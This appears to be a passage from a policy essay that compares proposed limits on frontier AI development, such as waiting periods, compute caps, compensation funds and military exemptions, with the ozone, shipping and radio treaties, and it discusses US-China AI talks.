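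On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a possible American law that would make companies wait before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself.

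### Support for a statement and acceptance of a limit

A company has accepted a binding limit only if someone outside the company can enforce it when complying becomes expensive. Most of the steps taken in 2026 do not meet this condition.

| Step | What a developer has to do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders the access of an employee | Nobody, though evaluators can report problems |
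| White House accord | Set up internal controls and outside audits | Nobody |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | Wait 60 to 90 days | The US government, if Congress passes the law |

The longer the wait, the less time a company would have to use its newest model to help build the next one. If a company finished a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would leave 76 days for this, a 60-day wait would leave 30, and a 90-day wait would leave none.

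Amodei's proposal is the closest any of these companies has come to DuPont's position in 1986, because he is asking for a law that would hold his own company to a numerical requirement. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and a national law would not bind developers in China.

Anthropic has also accepted some cost without a law requiring it, by delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI* (2026). Investors did not obviously object, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

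Critics see a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says large developers could shut out everyone else through rules that only they can afford to follow. Free CFC allowances similarly favoured established producers.

The support would still have value if the motive were selfish, as DuPont's was. But a selfish motive suggests that the support would last only as long as the limit didn't weaken the company's position. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The support would be much harder to maintain if a limit stopped the leaders from advancing while their competitors caught up.

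American AI companies also have less to fear from national law than DuPont did in 1986. A few states have passed laws on frontier AI, and the legislators behind three of them urged the companies to coordinate in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The new Democratic majority improves the chances of some law on AI development, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, but Trump could veto it.

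DuPont wanted American rules to match the international ones, and Altman has likewise asked for consistent federal requirements. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Amodei would let states go further than Congress in most areas. A company that mainly wanted protection from stricter laws would be unlikely to ask for that.

### What a restricted developer could sell instead

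DuPont could stop selling CFCs and sell the same customers another refrigerant, because they wanted cold refrigerators and didn't care which gas cooled them. AI customers pay for what a model can do, and the same general ability makes the strongest models dangerous. A weaker model is usually a worse product, so it isn't a substitute in the way another refrigerant was.

Restricted developers would arguably still have plenty to sell. Under a cap on new training, they could keep selling existing models unless the treaty banned those too, and no rival could take their customers with a stronger one. Many businesses have barely begun to use the models they can already buy. Under Amodei's waiting period, a company could sell its newest model while it waited, because the restriction covers only the model's use in building later ones.

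Developers could also make models that customers trust more. Mowshowitz expects companies would sell more if they moved some of their effort from capability to safety, since an unreliable model is of little use to a bank. Developers could also sell narrower systems built for a particular job. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, lists protein structures, new materials and drugs as areas where AI already speeds up research. A system that only designs proteins can't break into computers, although it might help someone design a toxin.

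But if these products were as profitable as stronger general models, companies would have less reason to race. A treaty could make safer AI more profitable by removing its riskier competitors, as the limits on CFCs did for CFC substitutes.

The comparison works less well for prices. DuPont could expect to charge more for substitutes than for CFCs. Under a fixed compute cap, better algorithms and cheaper chips would each year let more companies build a model at the permitted level. The leaders would lose their advantage, and prices would probably fall. Licences might keep some competitors out, but free downloadable models would still hold prices down.

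Shareholders are another obstacle. Karpf mentions Anthropic's claim that it could eventually compete for $30 trillion of spending, much of which presumably depends on models that don't exist yet. A cap could wipe out a large part of the company's market value without affecting its current sales.

### Whom a compensation fund would pay

The Multilateral Fund paid factories in developing countries for the extra cost of giving up CFCs. The obvious losers from an AI treaty would be a few of the richest companies in the world, and voters would be unlikely to agree to compensate them for lost profits. Nobody could calculate those profits, because they depend on what a model that was never trained would have earned.

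A fund could pay for equipment instead. At 2025 prices of roughly $31,000 per H100 chip, retiring 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion, about 20 times what China received for ending its CFC production. The fund would need an early cut-off date, like the one the Multilateral Fund set for new factories, or companies would buy chips to be paid for scrapping them.

Paying countries that have no frontier developer would make more sense, because they would be giving up the chance to build one and might lose access to cheap uncertified models. The money could cover the price difference between a certified model and the free one a hospital would otherwise have used, and could also pay for regulators and local computing. The World Internet Conference report calls for equal access to AI development and mentions a UN report on voluntary ways to finance it.

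None of this would win over a country like China, which has its own developers and may value a lead in AI more than any payment. The Multilateral Fund helped bring China into the ozone treaty, but CFCs were not a source of military power, as AI may be.

### Warships, military radio and army fire extinguishers

SOLAS doesn't apply to warships or troopships. MARPOL exempts more ships, including any that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government service. Each party must still ensure that these ships follow the convention "so far as is reasonable and practicable", without impairing their operations.

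Article 48 of the ITU's Constitution leaves member states "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". These must still, as far as possible, follow the rules on distress calls and preventing harmful interference. If they also provide an ordinary public service, they must generally follow the rules for that service.

The Montreal Protocol has no general exemption for armed forces. A tonne of halon does the same damage to the ozone layer whether it comes from a tank's fire extinguisher or an office's. After production stopped, armed forces relied on stockpiles and recycled halon. The United States similarly counts military use of HFCs toward its national consumption limit. The military gets priority, and its reserved allowances for 2026, about 3% of the limit, leave less for everyone else.

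### What an exemption would leave of an AI treaty

The exemption for warships does little harm to SOLAS because a navy's ships are separate from the merchant fleet. Military and civilian AI are not separate in this way. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which also sell their models to civilians.

Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations but exempted military ones, and a defence ministry then ordered a run of 10²⁶ from a private developer. The developer couldn't sell the resulting model, but its engineers would learn how to build one. They might also train smaller, permitted models on the large model's answers. Inspectors couldn't enter the data centre to check that the run was military. If the danger is that people lose control of a very capable model, that danger is the same whoever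 pays for the training.

Existing proposals disagree about whether a treaty should cover military AI. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty covers armed forces, while Trager and colleagues leave military AI to separate agreements. Separate talks have so far produced little that is binding. The World Internet Conference report lists international summits on military AI since 2023, which have issued a call to action and a "blueprint".

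Governments could count military computing towards a national total, as the United States does with military HFCs, but neither of the draft compute treaties has such a total. A narrower exemption might work better, allowing armed forces to keep secret how they use a model if inspectors had approved the training run that produced it. Governments would still have to let inspectors see the training of models they meant to use in war, and the United States and China may refuse.

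### Washington and Beijing

The American government has so far refused binding limits. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins". At his meeting with President Xi Jinping later that month, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

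That meeting did produce an agreement to talk. The official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue".

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen the following week, and The Straits Times expected another meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December. None of the announced plans includes a limit on either country's developers.

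Talks that produce no limits at first can still lead to them later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no cuts in CFCs, and two years later governments agreed to cuts in the Montreal Protocol. But governments were already negotiating over CFCs by 1985, and neither superpower thought its place in the world depended on making more of them.

The United States and China would also want different things from a limit. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are usually six to 12 months behind the best American ones, so a fixed cap that lasted longer than a year might erase the American lead. He wants to preserve that lead and keep the export controls on chips. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance.

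Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes an earlier failure of this kind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear materials under international control. One work she reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The same work argues that the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

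The World Internet Conference report gives some idea of what Chinese companies might support, since its contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax. It recommends a UN-centred framework and criticises export controls. It also argues that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models", because AI systems can act on their own, keep changing and spread into every industry, which makes it hard to say where a regulator's responsibility should end. International rules take years to negotiate, while models change within months.

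This is a good argument against founding an IMO for AI and expecting it to work as the IMO does, but a weaker one against borrowing individual practices. The report recommends borrowing shipping's common standards and accident investigations. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, says even a failed comparison can be valuable because we learn why a policy wouldn't work for AI.
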